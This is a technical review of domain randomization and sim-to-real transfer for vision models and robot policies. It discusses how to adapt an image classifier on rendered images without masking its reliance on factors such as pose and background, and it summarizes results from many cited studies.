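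Variety of textures mattered more than the number of images. Tobin and colleagues found that, with 10,000 training images, error grew markedly when they used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000. They changed the lighting together with the textures, so some of this effect may come from the lighting. They had expected the network to need pretraining on ImageNet photographs. Pretraining did help when there were few renders, giving fairly accurate results with 5,000 images, but with many renders a network that started from random weights did nearly as well.

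### Detecting cars and simple shapes

In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) tested whether the method would work for cars in street scenes, which are harder to detect than a block on a table. They trained car detectors on 100,000 deliberately unrealistic images. To make these, they placed 3D car models at random positions over random photographs, covered the cars with textures from other photographs, and added floating geometric shapes as distractors. They also trained the same detectors on the virtual driving videos from *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, which imitate real videos from the KITTI dataset as closely as possible. They tested both sets of detectors on 500 real KITTI images and scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms.

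| Detector | Trained on randomized renders | Trained on the virtual copies | Gain from randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 | +10.2 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 | +6.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 | −1.6 |

Two of the three detectors scored higher when trained on the randomized renders than on the virtual copies, even though the virtual copies had the advantage of reproducing scenes from the test collection. The best detector scored about the same with either set. The randomized set held 40 times as many images, which makes the comparison less clean. The team also stopped training when the score on the test images levelled off, which inflates every score in the table.

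Tremblay and colleagues also tested the recipe in a separate run with a different network inside the detector. The full recipe scored 73.7. The score fell by 6.1 points with fixed lights, 4.7 without random car textures, 2.2 with half as many textures, 1.7 without ordinary image adjustments such as cropping and contrast, and about 1 without the floating shapes.

Further training on 6,000 real KITTI images still improved detection a great deal. The best detector then reached 98.5, 2.1 points higher than with training on the real images alone. So when real images are plentiful, adding randomized renders helps only modestly.

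The team also tested an earlier proposal to freeze the network's early layers, which had been trained on photographs, and train only the later ones on renders. Freezing lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 78.1 to 66.4 and R-FCN's from 71.5 to 69.4. Tremblay and colleagues suspect that full training on such varied images can improve the early layers. The finding also gives testers reason for caution, because training that helps the detector handle renders also changes the layers that extract its visual features.

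Their recipe placed cars at random, without context such as the way parked cars line up along a kerb. They thought this might explain why their detectors raised more false alarms than rival detectors when set to find nearly every car. A follow-up, *Structured Domain Randomization* (2018), added scene structure to the randomization. Detectors trained on its images did better on KITTI than those trained on other synthetic data or on real data from a different source.

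#### A moving camera that brought no gain

Borrego, Dehban and colleagues (2018), in *Applying Domain Randomization to Synthetic Data for Object Category Detection*, tested whether varying the camera viewpoint across training renders improves detection. They trained a detector to find boxes, cylinders and spheres, using either 30,000 renders from a fixed viewpoint or 30,000 from widely varying viewpoints. They tested it on 49 real photographs, before and after fine-tuning on 175 others. The table shows mean average precision over the three shapes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

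| Training renders | Renders only | After fine-tuning on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed viewpoint | 58.0 | 83.2 |
| Varying viewpoints | 58.0 | 74.8 |
| None (detector trained on COCO, a large photograph collection) | – | 66.0 |

Varying the viewpoint did not improve results before fine-tuning and made them 8.4 points worse after it. The photographs were all taken from similar viewpoints, and Borrego and colleagues expect the varied training to help when the camera moves. They also moved the light along with the camera in the varied set, so the viewpoint may not be the only cause of the drop. Small differences are unreliable with 49 test photographs, but 8.4 points is probably more than noise.

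The same study left out one kind of random texture at a time. Removing Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that resembles clouds or marble, lowered the final score from 78.9 to 69.0. Removing flat colours raised it to 84.1. Ani, Basevi and Leonardis (2020), in *Quantifying the Use of Domain Randomization*, found a similar ranking when they trained networks to locate a cracker box: patterned textures such as zig-zags worked better than flat colours or gradients. Their test images were also renders, with textures scanned from the real box, so the result concerns transfer between two kinds of render. They could largely predict the ranking without training on the task, by passing the training and test images through a classifier trained on ImageNet and measuring how far apart the features lay. The prediction was less reliable for textures with Perlin noise.

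### Which settings matter for robots

Researchers long tended to use all the randomizations together, which made it hard to tell which ones helped. In *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation*, Garcia, Strudel and colleagues (2023) tested them separately on an easy-to-run proxy task. They trained a network on renders to locate three coloured cubes and measured its error on 250 real images. Without randomization the error was 7.55 cm. Random textures on the robot, table, walls and floor cut it to 2.52 cm. Adding random lighting left it about the same, at 2.66 cm, while small changes in object colour brought it to 1.62 cm and small changes in camera position and angle brought it to 1.33 cm.

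They then used the same settings to train policies, networks that turn camera images into robot movements, for seven tasks such as stacking cubes and straightening a rope. Policies trained with only two-dimensional image adjustments failed every trial on the real robot. Adding random textures raised the average to 11.3 successes in 20 trials, adding random lights and object colours raised it to 14.0, and adding camera variation raised it to 18.6. Textures from a library of 1,203 realistic surface materials worked much better than random colours and checker patterns, which weakens the early view that realism hardly matters.

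Most later work also suggests that realistic rendering helps. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open doors. Without visual randomization, success fell to between 5 and 20%. Random lighting with solid colours, roughly the 2017 method, still performed worse than realistic materials. Jin and colleagues found that ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light through the scene, improved performance on real robots, but finer ray tracing added little.

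#### Policies that take images and language

Since about 2023, many robot policies have been vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Jin and colleagues ran the largest test of randomization for such models, with more than 10,000 trials on real robots. They trained one model entirely in simulation on 100 demonstrations per task, randomizing one setting or several. They then tested it on five tasks with a real two-armed robot while varying the tablecloth, lighting, objects, distractors and object positions. The table gives success rates averaged over the five tasks.

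| Randomized in training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Distractor objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera position and background | 34.2% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Table height and camera position helped most. Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation strengthens the link between a model's visual input and its movements. This ranking is weak evidence about which settings matter for classifiers, because a classifier only has to name the bowl, not reach for it at its actual height. Distractors had a small effect, unlike in the early block-locating experiments and in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), which found distractors more important than textures for estimating an object's position. A likely reason is that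 networks trained from scratch have to learn from the renders what to ignore, while vision-language-action models start from models that already recognize many objects.

Jin and colleagues also compared randomizing the render settings once per demonstration with randomizing them for every frame. Randomizing every frame raised real-world success rates by 2.7 to 8.4 percentage points, depending on the task, when they varied the camera position, and by 1.9 to 12.9 points when they varied the background. For lighting, the gain was at most 2.3 points.

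Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AffordSim*, ran a smaller experiment of the same type, in which a robot picked up a banana and put it on a plate. Their best policy, Pi 0.5, succeeded in 50% of trials when they randomized the object's position and orientation, the lighting and the background, using backgrounds reconstructed from photographs of the real workplace. It succeeded in 40% with random textures in place of those backgrounds, and in 30% with no background randomization. Success fell to 10% when they kept the object's position and orientation fixed in training. Each condition had only ten trials, so a 10-point difference is a single trial, and only the drop to 10% is convincing.

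The ranking of lighting randomization depended on the test. It made little difference in Garcia and colleagues' experiments and a moderate difference in Jin and colleagues', but removing it lowered the door-opening robot's performance by 15 to 30%. In *VLK* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots on synthetic images, it helped much more than camera randomization. Walking succeeded in 41% of trials without randomization, 48% with random cameras, 87% with random lighting and 90% with both. The trials ran in a simulator that deliberately disturbed the lighting and the camera, so they measure resistance to the disturbances the designers chose.

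### When wide ranges hurt

Several experiments found that a moderate range of randomization worked best, even though a wider range covers more of reality. Garcia and colleagues' robot had to put a red cube on a green one, so they left the objects' textures alone and shifted only their colours. Shifts that were too small left the network sensitive to differences between real and simulated colours, and large shifts made it confuse one cube with the other. The condition from the start of this section did not hold, because the right answer depended on the colour.

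Camera ranges have an optimum for a different reason. The real camera's position was roughly known, so training on distant viewpoints made the problem harder without covering any view that would occur in use. Garcia and colleagues got the best results by shifting the camera up to 10 cm and 0.05 radians (about 3°). Borrego and colleagues found that a fixed camera worked better than a moving one. In the conference version, *The Impact of Domain Randomization on Object Detection*, Dehban, Borrego and colleagues concluded that designers should randomize only what they expect to vary in use, so a moving viewpoint suits a robot with moving eyes but harms a system with a fixed camera. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), copying the real camera's fixed internal geometry improved detection of industrial parts.

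Li and colleagues trained Pi 0.5 with the object placed at random within windows of increasing width, while the real object always lay within a 10 cm window. Success was 30% with a 10 cm training window, 50% with 20 cm and 40% with 30 cm. Training on a somewhat wider range than the real one may therefore help, but the evidence is weak. The wider windows also came with more demonstrations, and the fall from 50% to 40% is again a difference of one trial in ten.

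In robot control, wide randomization ranges can make behaviour over-cautious. *Physical AI* warns of this in general terms, and *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured it by randomizing physical properties of a simulated walking robot. The robot's error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after training on narrow ranges, 0.20 on medium ones and 0.27 on wide ones. Large variation can also prevent reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from converging. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore widens the ranges gradually once the robot succeeds often enough. Over-cautious movement is not a concern for a classifier, but gradual widening could help if its training becomes unstable.

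Designers still choose most randomization ranges by judgement. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, with only small camera changes around the measured position, and reports that the ranges were not tuned extensively.

### What carries over to testing a classifier

These experiments trained models on renders to get good results on real images, whereas a classifier test shows renders to a model trained on photographs to learn about the model as it is. Only one result above comes from a test of the second kind. Dehban and colleagues also tested their detectors on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. Fine-tuning on real photographs had improved the detectors on photographs but made them worse on CLEVR, which is rendering shift caused by training on photographs.

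The robotics advice that carries over best is to vary the adaptation set. If every adaptation render has the same lamp and the same grey floor, the model can learn that lamp and floor and still do badly on test renders with others. High accuracy on uniform renders is easy to get. Dehban and colleagues trained a detector on 200 CLEVR images, and it scored above 98 out of 100 on the whole validation set because CLEVR varies so little. The texture experiment by Tobin and colleagues suggests using the rendering budget for different settings before extra images, and the results of Jin and colleagues support using new settings for every image.

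Unlike the roboticist, who must guess what the real workplace will look like, the tester makes the test renders and can draw the nuisance settings for adaptation from the same distribution P. The adaptation set then covers the test conditions by construction, without needing extreme ranges that might make adaptation harder.

Adaptation must use only ordinary values of the factor being tested, so the usual robotics recipes need editing. The jump from 10% to 50% in Li and colleagues' banana task shows how strongly the range of object positions and orientations in training can affect which cases a model handles. Tremblay and colleagues tilted the camera by up to 30° either way, which in a test of pose amounts to tilting the car. They also put cars in front of random photographs, so the background gave the detector no information about where cars appear. Copying this in a test of background would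 teach the classifier to disregard context. In a background test on chairs, the adaptation set should vary the kitchens and living rooms behind them but leave out mountain meadows.

None of this shows that a model trained on randomized renders keeps the cues it used before. Robotics researchers had no reason to check, since they judged a network by its success on real images, which can improve when the network switches to different features. One of Garcia and colleagues' experiments suggests that such a switch can be large. A policy trained on 150 real demonstrations stacked cubes in 20 of 20 trials on the usual table, but in only 1 of 20 with a patterned cloth over the table. A policy trained first on renders with random table textures, and then on the same 150 demonstrations, succeeded in 20 of 20 trials with the cloth. A test for reliance on the table's appearance would therefore have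 been positive for the first policy and negative for the second. The second policy trained on renders before real images, whereas a tester would use the reverse order. But a classifier that relies on the surface beneath a chair could lose that reliance in the same way if the adaptation set randomizes floors, and it would then pass a background test that the original classifier would fail.

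## Adapting a classifier on renders at ordinary factor values

Adaptation should teach a classifier to handle renders without changing how much it relies on the factor. To reduce the risk of changing that reliance, the tester chooses the adaptation images carefully and restricts how much of the model can change.

### The procedure

For a test of pose, the adaptation set contains renders of chairs and of every other class for which the tester has 3D models. Each class appears only in its own ordinary poses, with nuisance settings drawn the same way as in the test. Ibrahim and colleagues used essentially this design, and the next section describes their results.

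Training on these renders alone would be a mistake. If only 30 classes have 3D models, the classifier would learn that the other 970 ImageNet classes never occur, and nothing would stop its accuracy on photographs from falling. The tester therefore mixes the renders with the original training photographs, which roboticists call co-training, and minimizes a weighted loss:

L(w) = (1 − λ) L_photo(w) + λ L_render(w)

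L_photo and L_render are the average errors on photographs and on renders, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the renders. Without this weight, 2,000 renders added to 1.2 million photographs would make up less than 0.2% of the loss. A larger λ closes the rendering gap faster, but the photographs then do less to preserve the model's original behaviour. They do little to preserve it at unusual factor values in any case, because hardly any of them show overturned chairs.

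After each pass through the data, the tester measures accuracy at ordinary values on objects outside the adaptation set, and stops adapting when that accuracy levels off. Accuracy on the adaptation objects would keep rising as the model memorized them. The final test needs objects used neither for adaptation nor for deciding when to stop, so the 3D models must be split into three groups. Unusual renders must not inform any choice during adaptation, because a tester who tries five values of λ and keeps the one with the best accuracy on overturned chairs has selected for a small pose drop.

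If accuracy on upright renders rises from 62% to 88%, close to the 90% on photographs, the tester can go on to test overturned chairs. If it levels off at 70%, most of the gap remains, and a low score on overturned chairs is nearly as ambiguous as before. The tester then needs better renders or a larger update.

The test may still be untrustworthy after adaptation closes the gap at ordinary factor values. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and concludes that reducing a discrepancy does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests agree. It distinguishes false alarms, failures that would not occur in reality, from false confidence, which arises when the simulation is too easy. Adaptation is meant to remove false alarms, but it can create false confidence if it also teaches the model to handle the factor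 being tested.

### Small updates: normalization statistics and the last layer

A sensible rule is to try the smallest change first, and a larger one only if accuracy on renders at ordinary factor values stays well below accuracy on photographs. The table lists the main options for ResNet-50.

| What changes | Adjustable numbers | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization statistics | 53,000 | a shift that all the renders share |
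| Last layer (linear probe) | 2.0 million | useful features with the wrong weights |
| First block of layers | 0.2 million | changes in brightness, blur or fine texture |
| All weights | 25.6 million | features that are poor or missing |

The number of weights is only a rough guide to the effect of adapting them. The first block has a tenth as many weights as the last layer, but every later layer depends on its output.

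Normalization statistics are the means and variances that batch-normalization layers store. Such a layer subtracts each feature's mean over the training photographs and rescales the result by its spread. If renders have smoother surfaces than photographs, a feature that responds to fine detail will have a lower mean on renders, and the later layers will receive values outside their usual range. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, re-estimated the statistics on new images and left all the weights alone. Their estimate of each mean blends old and new:

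mean = N/(N + n) × mean_photo + n/(N + n) × mean_new

Here n is the number of new images, and N sets the weight of the old mean. The same rule applies to the variance. The method needs no labels. On ImageNet photographs with corruptions such as blur and noise, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%, or to 48.6% with batches of only eight images.

The gains were smaller on other kinds of shift. The error fell from 63.8% to 59.9% on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and only from 78.2% to 76.0% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings. Schneider and colleagues infer that corrupted images still contain the features the model relies on, whereas on ObjectNet the main problem is which features the model learned to use. This is very close to the distinction between rendering shift and factor reliance, but one of their experiments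 weakens the inference. When they shuffled the corruptions so that each batch mixed several types, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%, although the same corruptions could be corrected one at a time. The small gain on ObjectNet may therefore mean only that its shift varies from image to image.

Randomized nuisance settings cause the same difficulty, because the statistics can correct only what the renders have in common. The tester can avoid this by computing separate statistics from upright renders for each draw of the settings, then applying them to both upright and overturned renders from that draw. The upright renders used for this should cover many classes, since statistics from chairs alone would also subtract what chairs have in common.

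This correction does not help every model. It helped a large network trained on ImageNet, but not the same network after pre-training on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and it made a still larger version slightly worse. It can't be applied to most vision transformers because they have no batch-normalization statistics to re-estimate.

The next step up is a linear probe, which retrains only the last layer. The frozen layers turn each image into a list of features (2,048 in ResNet-50), and the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. If rendering weakens a feature that the chair score depends on, retraining can increase that feature's weight. But it can't add new features. If nothing in the network responds to an overturned chair, training the last layer on upright renders won't change that, and the test will still reveal the fault.

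However, a probe can change the balance between existing features. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied a hair-colour classifier for which gender had become a misleading cue, because the two were correlated in the training photographs. They retrained one part of the network at a time on a small set without that correlation. Retraining the last layer worked best, raising the score from 27.8% to 86.2%. The same could happen by accident in a test of reliance on background if the adaptation set shows toasters, desks and chairs in the same dozen rooms, since the probe would learn to disregard the rooms. The adaptation set therefore has to show each class against its ordinary backgrounds, with toasters mostly in kitchens and desks mostly in offices.

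### Updating the early layers

Lee and colleagues update one group of neighbouring layers and freeze the rest, a method they call surgical fine-tuning. They found that the best group to update depends on the type of shift, and that the first group was best for changes in the image itself.

A two-layer network shows why. Let its output be v·φ(Bx), where x is the image, B and v are the weights of the first and last layers, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that a render is x′ = Ax, so that each pixel is a fixed mixture of the pixels in the matching photograph, as with a change in brightness or a blur. If A is invertible, replacing B with BA⁻¹ gives

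BA⁻¹x′ = BA⁻¹Ax = Bx

The last layer then receives the same input it would have received from the photograph. If A is the same for every render, a correction learned on upright chairs also holds for overturned ones, which the test requires. Lee and colleagues prove that retraining the last layer can't always repair such a shift, because the frozen first layer may already have lost the necessary information.

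Their experiments support this. They adapted a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to corrupted versions of those photographs, using 1,000 images for each corruption. Average accuracy was 52.6% without adaptation, 79.9% after they updated all the weights and 82.8% after they updated only the first block. The pattern also appeared in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. On tissue slides from different hospitals, which differ mainly in lighting, CLIP's accuracy was 86.2% without adaptation, 92.3% with all weights updated and 95.6% with only the first layer updated. On satellite photographs from different regions, where the buildings differ, updating the first layer raised accuracy only from 35.5% to 36.0%, while updating the last three blocks raised it to 44.9%.

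Rendering shift is partly of the first type, because flat lighting and smooth textures change the image everywhere. But a chair model with no detail on its underside differs from a real chair in a way that no fixed A describes. The tester can find which type dominates by adapting each block separately on ordinary renders and comparing accuracy on held-out objects. Lee and colleagues showed that such a comparison can locate damage. They added noise to the weights of a network's first block, then retrained one part at a time. Retraining the first block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while retraining the last layer reached only 33.7%.

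A method that needs only one training run gives each group of weights a learning rate proportional to the size of its gradient divided by the size of the weights. On average, this did better than updating all the weights equally, but not as well as trying each block. Whether the weights are chosen this way or by trying each block, the choice is based on accuracy at ordinary factor values, which doesn't show whether the classifier still relies on the cue being tested.

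Lee and colleagues point out that freezing helped in these experiments because adaptation data were scarce. A tester can make any number of renders, but if they come from only a few 3D models per class, the data are still scarce.

### How full fine-tuning distorts features

Updating all the weights, or full fine-tuning, usually gives the best accuracy on images like those used for the update. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared it with a linear probe on ten tests whose images differed from the training images. On new images of the training type, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and the probe 82.9%. On the shifted images, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and the probe 66.2%. The difference was largest for models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where fine-tuning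 scored 55.5% and the probe 79.7%.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features for the kind of input it trains on without changing the others to match. A small example, adapted to chairs, shows how this can produce a false verdict about pose. Suppose a network computes one feature from two cues, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and its score for "chair" is v × h. The cue x₁ is a backrest above a seat, which only upright chairs show, and x₂ is a set of legs pointing upwards, which only overturned chairs show. The right score for any chair is 1. Pre-training has given both cues a weight of 0.5, so h is the same for both poses. The tester adds a new last layer with v = 0 and trains on upright chairs, for which x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

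The squared error is (vb₁ − 1)². Gradient descent changes b₂ in proportion to x₂, which is always zero here, so b₂ stays at 0.5. It changes v in proportion to b₁ and b₁ in proportion to v, which for small steps keeps v² − b₁² at its starting value of −0.25. Training ends when vb₁ = 1. Solving the two equations gives v ≈ 0.94 and b₁ ≈ 1.06.

| Method | v | b₁ | b₂ | Score, upright | Score, overturned |
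|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Probe, then full fine-tuning | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

After full fine-tuning, the score of 0.47 looks like reliance on upright poses, although the pre-trained feature did not depend on them. Training the last layer first prevents this, because no error on upright chairs remains to change the features when fine-tuning starts. It would not hide a real fault, since all three methods would give overturned chairs a score of zero if pre-training had set b₂ to zero.

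The problem remains even if the classifier keeps its original last layer. Suppose v = 2 in that layer, and rendering weakens both cues from 1 to 0.8, so that upright and overturned renders both score 0.8. Full fine-tuning on upright renders raises their score to 1 but leaves overturned ones at 0.81. Retraining only the last layer gives v = 2.5 and raises both scores to 1. Full fine-tuning closed the rendering gap only in the pose it trained on, although the gap was the same in both poses.

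In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, training the last layer first and then all the weights gave the best average accuracy on both the training type of image (85.7%) and shifted images (68.9%). In one test, this order moved the features about 20 times less than plain fine-tuning did. Even when they stopped fine-tuning at the point with the best accuracy on the shifted images, it reached 61.3% on those images, while training only the last layer reached 67.1%. The stopping rule in the procedure above therefore protects against memorized objects but not against distorted features.

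The probe's advantage over fine-tuning depends on good pre-trained features and a large difference between training and test images. With a weaker pre-trained network, fine-tuning did better than the probe on shifted images, by 71% to 66%. It also did better, by 92.3% to 82.7%, where the test images closely resembled the training images. If a classifier's features work poorly on renders, the probe may leave much of the gap, and the tester will have to update more of the network.

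A further compromise for large vision and vision-language models is to restrict the form of the update instead of its location. Low-rank adaptation freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trained correction UVᵀ, where U and V have only a few columns. For a 768 × 768 matrix and eight columns, the correction has 12,288 trainable parameters, about 2% of the 589,824 in W. It can change a layer's output in only eight directions, but by any amount, so it can still distort features. Another option, which Kumar and colleagues call promising, is to average the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, which pulls the adapted model back towards the one under test.

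### Freezing a feature extractor trained on photographs

Updating every layer also did large harm in experiments with renders, though not in every case. In *On Pre-Trained Image Features and Synthetic Images for Deep Learning*, Hinterstoisser, Lepetit and colleagues (2017) trained detectors to find ten specific objects, including toys and household items. They scanned the objects, rendered them with simple graphics over cluttered photographs, and tested the detectors on about 1,000 real images from each of two cameras. The early and middle layers, which form the detector's feature extractor, were pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The table gives mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the larger extractor.

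| Training | PtGrey camera | Asus camera |
|---|---|---|
| Renders, all layers updated | 0.374 | 0.000 |
| Renders, extractor frozen | 0.725 | 0.617 |
| Frozen for 1.2 million steps, then all updated | 0.709 | 0.061 |
| Real photographs | 0.764 | 0.719 |

With the extractor frozen, training on renders came within 5% of training on photographs for the first camera. Unfreezing the extractor late in training barely reduced performance for one camera but severely reduced it for the other. Freezing did not always work. With the Asus camera, a smaller frozen extractor reached only 0.171 after training on renders, compared with 0.681 after training on photographs.

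To find the reason, Hinterstoisser and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of images, each a photograph of an object and the same photograph with a render of the object pasted over it in the same pose. The frozen extractor gave the two images in a pair similar features, which suggests that an extractor trained on photographs often represents renders well already and that updating the later layers may be enough. After fine-tuning on renders alone, the features lay further apart, which is a reason to keep photographs in the adaptation data.

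By contrast, freezing lowered the scores of Tremblay and colleagues' car detectors. The data may explain the difference, because Hinterstoisser and colleagues gave each object its own scanned texture instead of thousands of random ones. With heavy randomization, updating all the weights may not hurt accuracy, but it could still change how much the classifier relies on the cue under test.

### Adapting without labels

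Label-free methods adapt the model without using labels that identify which renders show a chair, so it has less opportunity to learn new ways of recognizing chairs. They don't save the tester work, because the renderer supplies labels automatically.

One such method aligns the features of the two kinds of image. Sarkar and Stricker (2019), in *Simple Domain Adaptation for CAD based Object Recognition*, used it while training a network on renders of five textured objects. They computed the covariance matrix of the network's features on renders, C_S, and on unlabelled photographs, C_T. They then transformed each render's feature vector s in two steps. The first removes the correlations found in renders, and the second adds those found in photographs:

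s′ = s C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2)

Average recall on about 3,000 photographs was 0.98, compared with 0.79 for an earlier network trained on plain renders. Sarkar and Stricker had also improved the lighting and materials of their renders, so how much of the gain came from alignment is unknown. They computed C_T from the test photographs, which may have inflated the recall.

A tester can use the same formula to make the features of test renders resemble those of photographs, without changing any of the classifier's weights, including its last layer. Both matrices should come from images at ordinary factor values, with similar proportions of each class. If C_S included overturned chairs, the transformation could erase part of the difference between poses that the test is supposed to measure.

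Label-free methods that change weights are riskier. Lee and colleagues tested one that updates the network to make its predictions on each new image more certain. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 46.5% without adaptation. It fell to 1.8% when updates to all the weights accumulated from image to image, and rose to 49.0% when only the first block was updated.

### Translating the renders instead of changing the model

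The tester can also leave the classifier unchanged and use an image generator to make each render look like a photograph, so that the test measures the original classifier. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (2024) describes two common generators for driving images. Pix2pix learns from matched pairs, such as a simulated and a real image of the same road, while CycleGAN learns from unmatched collections of simulated and real images. Testers seldom have matched photographs of unusual scenes, so they usually use a generator trained on unmatched images or a large pre-trained one.

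Robotics researchers often translate in the other direction, from photograph to render, because their models were trained in simulation. In *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018) trained a grasping robot on renders with one fixed, plain appearance. They also trained a generator to convert heavily randomized renders to that appearance, using paired renders of the same scene. At run time, the generator converted real camera images into plain renders for the unchanged robot controller, although it had seen no real images in training. The robot grasped unfamiliar objects in 70% of attempts, almost double the rate with ordinary domain randomization. The team gave the tray, arm and background uniform colours but kept each object's texture so that the object would remain identifiable after translation. A classifier test needs translation from render to photograph, but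 it also requires deciding what the generator must preserve.

#### Translation in driving tests

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, tested unchanged lane-keeping systems on translated simulator images. They used diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, to add new conditions such as desert, forest or night, not just to make the renders look like photographs. One method edited the whole image according to a written instruction. Another, inpainting, kept the road pixels and repainted the rest. A third repainted the surroundings and then refined the whole image, guided by a map of its edges.

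Because a generator might bend the road, Baresi and colleagues used a segmentation network to outline the road before and after translation, and discarded images where the outlines differed too much. The share of images that passed this check ranged from 52% to 99% and was highest for inpainting. They then asked people whether pairs of images showed the same road. Of the 51 pairs that had passed the check and on which people agreed with each other, people judged three (about 6%) to show different roads.

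The tests exposed 600 failures in four driving systems, 20 times as many as the simulator's own conditions did. Editing by instruction produced the most failures, but people rated its images the least realistic, and Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of realism may have misled the driving systems. Some of the failures may therefore be false alarms caused by the generator.

#### What a generator may change

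Generators can alter objects even when prompted not to. *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (2026) applied the diffusion model FLUX to game-engine images with "no geometry changes" in the prompt, and reports significant changes to geometry and materials. On one driving dataset, FLUX combined with a second translator produced images whose statistics were close to those of real photographs. This similarity is measured between whole collections of images, so it can improve even as individual cars change shape.

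The signals that guide the generator also matter. *NeuralSRender* (2026) translated videos from a driving simulator, trained detectors on them and tested the detectors on real photographs. Average precision was 16.7 after training on the raw renders, 14.7 when only depth guided the translation, and 19.4 with the full set of guiding signals. Poorly guided translations can therefore be worse training data than the raw renders, though these figures do not directly measure how well translated images work as tests.

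*Physical AI Smart Spaces* (2026), a benchmark for tracking people and objects with many cameras, keeps the geometry, camera calibration and labels of each simulated scene fixed during translation, so that any change in results comes from appearance. This is sound if the generator preserves the geometry. Translation may also leave much of the shift in place. It reduced the average difference in style by about 40% in *Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025), which used a diffusion model to transfer a driving system from simulation to real vehicles.

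In a test of pose, if only the room is repainted, the chair may still cause errors because it is still a render. If the generator repaints the chair too, it may change the chair's shape. Photographs rarely show overturned chairs, so a generator trained mostly on photographs may draw them badly or make them look more upright. Drawing them badly would exaggerate the classifier's reliance on pose, while making them look more upright would conceal it. In a test of background, the generator may replace a strange setting with a more familiar one, which would remove the factor being tested.

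The renderer supplies the exact outline of the chair, so the tester can discard translated images in which the outline has moved, as Baresi and colleagues did for roads. The rejection rate needs to be similar for upright and overturned chairs. If the check rejects 5% of upright images and 60% of overturned ones, the remaining overturned chairs may be the easiest to recognize, which would make the measured factor drop too small.

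## What remains after adaptation: a study of eleven image models

Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to carrying out the whole method, from adaptation on ordinary renders to a test on unusual ones. They rendered 2,700 objects from the online library 3D Warehouse, 50 in each of 54 classes. Position, pose, size and lighting colour each took 101 evenly spaced values, and the background was one of 25 pictures of sky, water, a city, a home or grass. In about 1.1 million of the 7 million renders, one factor varies at a time. In the rest, factors vary in pairs or all together.

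All eleven models had been trained on real images, some on the standard ImageNet collection, some on a larger version with 14 million images, and CLIP on more than 400 million captioned images. Using renders with one ordinary value per factor, the team trained a linear probe on each model and, separately, fine-tuned all its weights. They chose the learning rate by accuracy at ordinary values, so the unusual renders did not influence it. They then tested each model on held-out objects, varying one factor at a time.

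Unlike in the previous section's procedure, the team mixed no photographs into the adaptation data, and each model needed a new last layer for the 54 classes. The results therefore describe the models' pre-trained features, not a finished classifier. "Ordinary" also meant typical of the adaptation renders, not of photographs. For pose this makes little difference, because photographs mostly show objects upright too. But the adaptation renders had a single fixed background, while sky and grass are common in photographs. A failure on a new background may therefore show only that adaptation made the model rely on the background in those renders.

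### Drops and accuracies give different verdicts

At ordinary values, accuracy on held-out objects averaged 72.26% after probing and 82.71% after fine-tuning. The table shows the average factor drops, in points, and the resulting accuracies at unusual values.

| Factor | Drop, probe | Drop, fine-tuned | Accuracy at unusual values, probe | Accuracy at unusual values, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
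| Pose | 42.03 | 49.99 | 30.23% | 32.72% |
| Background | 26.17 | 22.09 | 46.09% | 60.62% |
| Size | 22.69 | 20.20 | 49.57% | 62.51% |
| Position | 5.79 | 6.36 | 66.47% | 76.35% |
| Lighting colour | 2.08 | 3.22 | 70.18% | 79.49% |
| Average | 19.75 | 20.37 | 52.51% | 62.34% |

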